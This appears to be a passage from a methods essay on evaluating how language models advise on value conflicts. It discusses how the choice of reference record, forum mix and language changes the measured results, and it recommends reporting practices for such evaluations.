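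AITA posts are public, so researchers could have a model sort them into Anthropic's nine domains. They would also need to count only the requests to Claude that involve a value conflict. The remaining differences would come from who used each service, when they used it and what they asked.

### One set judged against two records

The invented example below shows how the choice of record can reverse a result. The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of each collection in each category. The last shows how often a tested model advises users to put their own wishes first.

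| Kind of conflict | Forum | Log | Synthetic set | Model puts the user first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 70 | 30 | 50 | 20% |
| Work | 20 | 40 | 30 | 80% |
| Health | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60% |

The synthetic set has 20 percentage points fewer family dilemmas than the forum, and 10 points more each about work and health. Compared with the log, the differences are the same size but in the opposite direction. The total variation distance is 0.20 in both cases, so the distance alone doesn't reveal this reversal. Adding family dilemmas to match the forum would move the set further from the log.

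The model puts the user first in 46% of the synthetic dilemmas. Weighting the same answers by the forum's shares gives 0.7 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 36%, and weighting them by the log's shares gives 0.3 × 20% + 0.4 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 56%. The model therefore seems to favour other people's wishes under the forum's weights and the user's under the log's.

The choice of weights can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model puts the user first in half of the dilemmas of every kind, so it scores 50% under any weights. It favours the user more than the first model does under the forum's weights, and less under the log's.

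### Four forums, two patterns

Forums also differ from one another. Chen and colleagues compared 5,728 dilemmas from four of them: 3,095 from r/AskWomenAdvice, 1,760 from r/CareerAdvice, 484 from r/FriendshipAdvice and 389 from r/AskMenAdvice. The dilemmas came from Bhatia and colleagues' collection, which ends in December 2022, so nearly all the posts predate ChatGPT.

GPT-4o named a core value for each option, producing 2,288 different values. In one post, a woman was deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, and GPT-4o chose "fulfillment" for moving and "stability" for staying.

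The researchers then used software to group similar values and had GPT-4o name the groups. Repeating this reduced the list to 175 values, then 33, then four: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. They had decided in advance to stop at four, so that number is not a result of the analysis.

For each forum, they drew a network of the 33 middle-level values. A line joins two values that appear on opposite sides of a dilemma, and it is thicker if this happens often. These were the three most common clashes in each forum:

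| Women's advice | Men's advice | Friendship advice | Career advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and respect | Security and respect | Security and connection | Stability and growth |
| Security and connection | Security and connection | Security and respect | Security and self-actualization |
| Security and commitment | Security and growth | Security and commitment | Stability and self-actualization |

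Security against respect, security against connection, and security against commitment are all among the five most common clashes in each of the women's, men's and friendship forums. None of them is in the top five in the career forum, where people mostly weigh stability or security against growth, self-actualization or advancement. A synthetic set of job dilemmas could therefore match the career forum well but lack the main conflicts in the other three.

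The attribute scores that Bhatia and colleagues calculated show the same division, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o's choice of labels created the pattern. But this evidence is only partly independent, because both studies used the same posts and the same model-written summaries of their costs and benefits.

Chen and colleagues report that the women's forum has the densest network of conflicting values, which they interpret as a wider variety of conflicts. Differences in the number of posts could explain some of this. The 33 values form 528 possible pairs, and each post adds at most one, so the 389 posts from the men's forum could cover no more than 74% of the pairs. Chen and colleagues resampled the posts 1,000 times to check for an effect of sample size, but they don't say whether they drew equal numbers from each forum.

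### What the models preferred

Chen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose an option in every dilemma. For each of the four broad values, they calculated how often a model chose it over each of the other three, then averaged the three results to get its winning rate. A win for one value is a loss for another, so the four rates must average 50%. The approximate rates below are calculated from that average and the differences the researchers published.

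| Value | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and growth | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| Achievement and impact | 51% | 55% | 53% |
| Security and stability | 51% | 48% | 52% |
| Benevolence and connection | 43% | 41% | 38% |

All three models preferred growth to benevolence in all four forums. The difference was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 comparisons; the exception was DeepSeek in the men's forum, which was small. Growth's lead over achievement was not significant overall for any model. About 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so option order explains little of the pattern.

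Chen and colleagues worry that such advice could gradually turn people's decisions away from care and connection. That is possible, but they didn't compare the models' choices with what people chose or what other Reddit users advised. People may often ask for advice when the option that preserves a relationship is the worse one. For instance, the researchers place "perseverance in love" under benevolence and connection, so advice to leave a cruel partner could count as a loss for that value.

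The clashes and winning rates depend on GPT-4o's value labels, though the models' choices between options don't. The three models' agreement can't confirm the labels, because the researchers used the same labels for all three. Two researchers made a better check by independently sorting 458 of the values into the four broad groups. They agreed on 92.4% of them, and the software's grouping matched theirs for 96.7% of the values they agreed on.

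That check supports the grouping, but not the assumption that each option has a single core value. The broad groups also hide some conflicts. Security versus stability is one of the five most common conflicts in the women's forum, but it is presumably missing from the winning rates because both values belong to the same broad group.

Some of the results depend heavily on the mix of forums. With Gemini, growth's win rate was 17.6 points above security's in the career forum but 1.8 points below it in the women's forum. On AITA, family and wedding posts together are three times as common as office posts, and giving the women's forum three times the weight of the career forum to match puts growth about 3 points ahead. Claude received 26 career requests for every 12 about relationships, and weighting the two forums by that ratio puts growth about 11 points ahead.

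This is only a rough illustration, since one women's forum represents all personal conflicts. The same calculation puts growth ahead of benevolence by about 16 points under one set of weights and 20 under the other, so the models prefer growth to benevolence in both cases. The size of growth's lead over security, however, depends mainly on which record the weights come from.

### Other languages and countries

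There is little evidence from non-English advice forums. Chen and colleagues cite research on Douban, a Chinese social network, but as they describe it, the research is about the relationship advice people give, such as putting safety and self-protection first. A reference distribution would also need to show how often each conflict comes up.

Most dilemma sets in other languages can't fill this gap. In *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), a model was given two opposed values and a topic, and wrote the Chinese dilemmas in everyday language. *MET* (2026) has people adapt existing stories to their own culture by changing details such as greetings and checking whether the situation could happen there. This can remove foreign details, but it is unlikely to add a kind of conflict the originals lacked.

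UniMoral, the multilingual set in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), takes its forum dilemmas from AITA and four other Reddit forums. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) describes UniMoral's scenarios as collected natively in each language, which is hard to reconcile with the use of Reddit, since nearly all of Reddit is in English. *One Model, Many Morals* also warns that translated tests don't represent the moral norms of people who speak the target language. That warning would apply to a Hindi translation of AITA, which still records what Reddit users worry about.

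*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) compares 847 AITA posts with 1,048 dilemmas adapted from an existing Chinese test. The AITA posts were mostly about families and the Chinese dilemmas mostly about institutions. Moral foundations theory puts both respect for parents and loyalty to an institution under authority, so the paper had to split that category to separate them. Someone comparing the collections using the original category could have missed the difference.

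On average, thirteen models judged the writer at fault in 39.6% of the AITA posts and 29.7% of the Chinese dilemmas. Li and colleagues warn against treating the gap as purely cultural, because the collections also differ in source, style and subject. The researchers had rewritten the Chinese dilemmas from multiple-choice questions into first-person stories. People had blamed the writer in about half of the cases in each collection, a far higher share than on AITA as a whole, so neither collection is a good source of weights.

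A model can judge the same conflict differently depending on the language of the conversation. *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025) translated AITA posts into Chinese and found that DeepSeek and Qwen then excused many writers whom they had blamed in English. The 2026 study found that translating an AITA story changed a model's rate of blame by 3.5 points on average, and having the model reason in the other language changed it by 7.2. Researchers who want to know how a model advises Chinese speakers therefore need its answers in Chinese as well as weights from a Chinese record.

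A survey can provide records where no suitable forum exists. According to Popular Science's *The 100 life decisions people dread most, according to psychologists*, University of Zurich researchers asked more than 4,380 people in Switzerland to describe one risky choice in their own words. Neuroscience News reports that decisions about jobs were the most common, with younger adults more often considering quitting and older ones considering whether to accept a new position. Risky choices don't always involve a conflict of values, but the same method would work with a question about such conflicts.

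Usage logs could help too, because they contain many languages. Conversations with Claude in Japanese and Chinese, for example, are more likely to be about caring for elderly relatives. A synthetic set checked only against AITA could have too few such dilemmas without anyone noticing.

### What a comparison should report

Anyone who compares a synthetic set with a real record should name the record and state the question its contributors were answering. "Reddit" is too vague because AITA and r/Advice differ so much, as do the career and friendship forums.

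The dates of a sample also matter. Bhatia and colleagues found that people posted more about work on weekdays and more about romance and family at weekends, so a sample from a few days could be misleading. A sample covering a longer period may be safer. Posts from March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, mentioned health only slightly more than posts from a year earlier, and the mix of risky choices in the Swiss survey stayed stable through the pandemic.

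Researchers should list their filters and say how much each one removed. Bhatia and colleagues dropped posts shorter than 500 characters or longer than 2,500, which probably excluded some of the most complicated conflicts. Anthropic reports that for one outside study of Claude conversations, its reviewers redacted or removed 1.9% of the groups they checked, containing 4.28% of the conversations. The company also plans to raise its minimum group size substantially, so a conflict may disappear from a later study without having become rarer.

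The report should also include the full taxonomy and the instructions for applying it. Anthropic warns that Claude's descriptions of groups sometimes overstate safety problems, partly because Claude's instructions slightly favour clear descriptions of harm. Publishing the instructions lets others see such biases and apply the same categories to a second record. Anthropic already tests each outside team's questions on WildChat before using them on Claude conversations, so reporting both sets of results would add little work.

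Researchers should publish the tested model's results for each kind of conflict, along with an overall average for each of at least two records, weighted by how often each kind occurs there. Readers with a different record can then calculate their own average. If the published averages differ, the range is more informative than a single combined average, because there may be no group of users with that averaged mix of conflicts.
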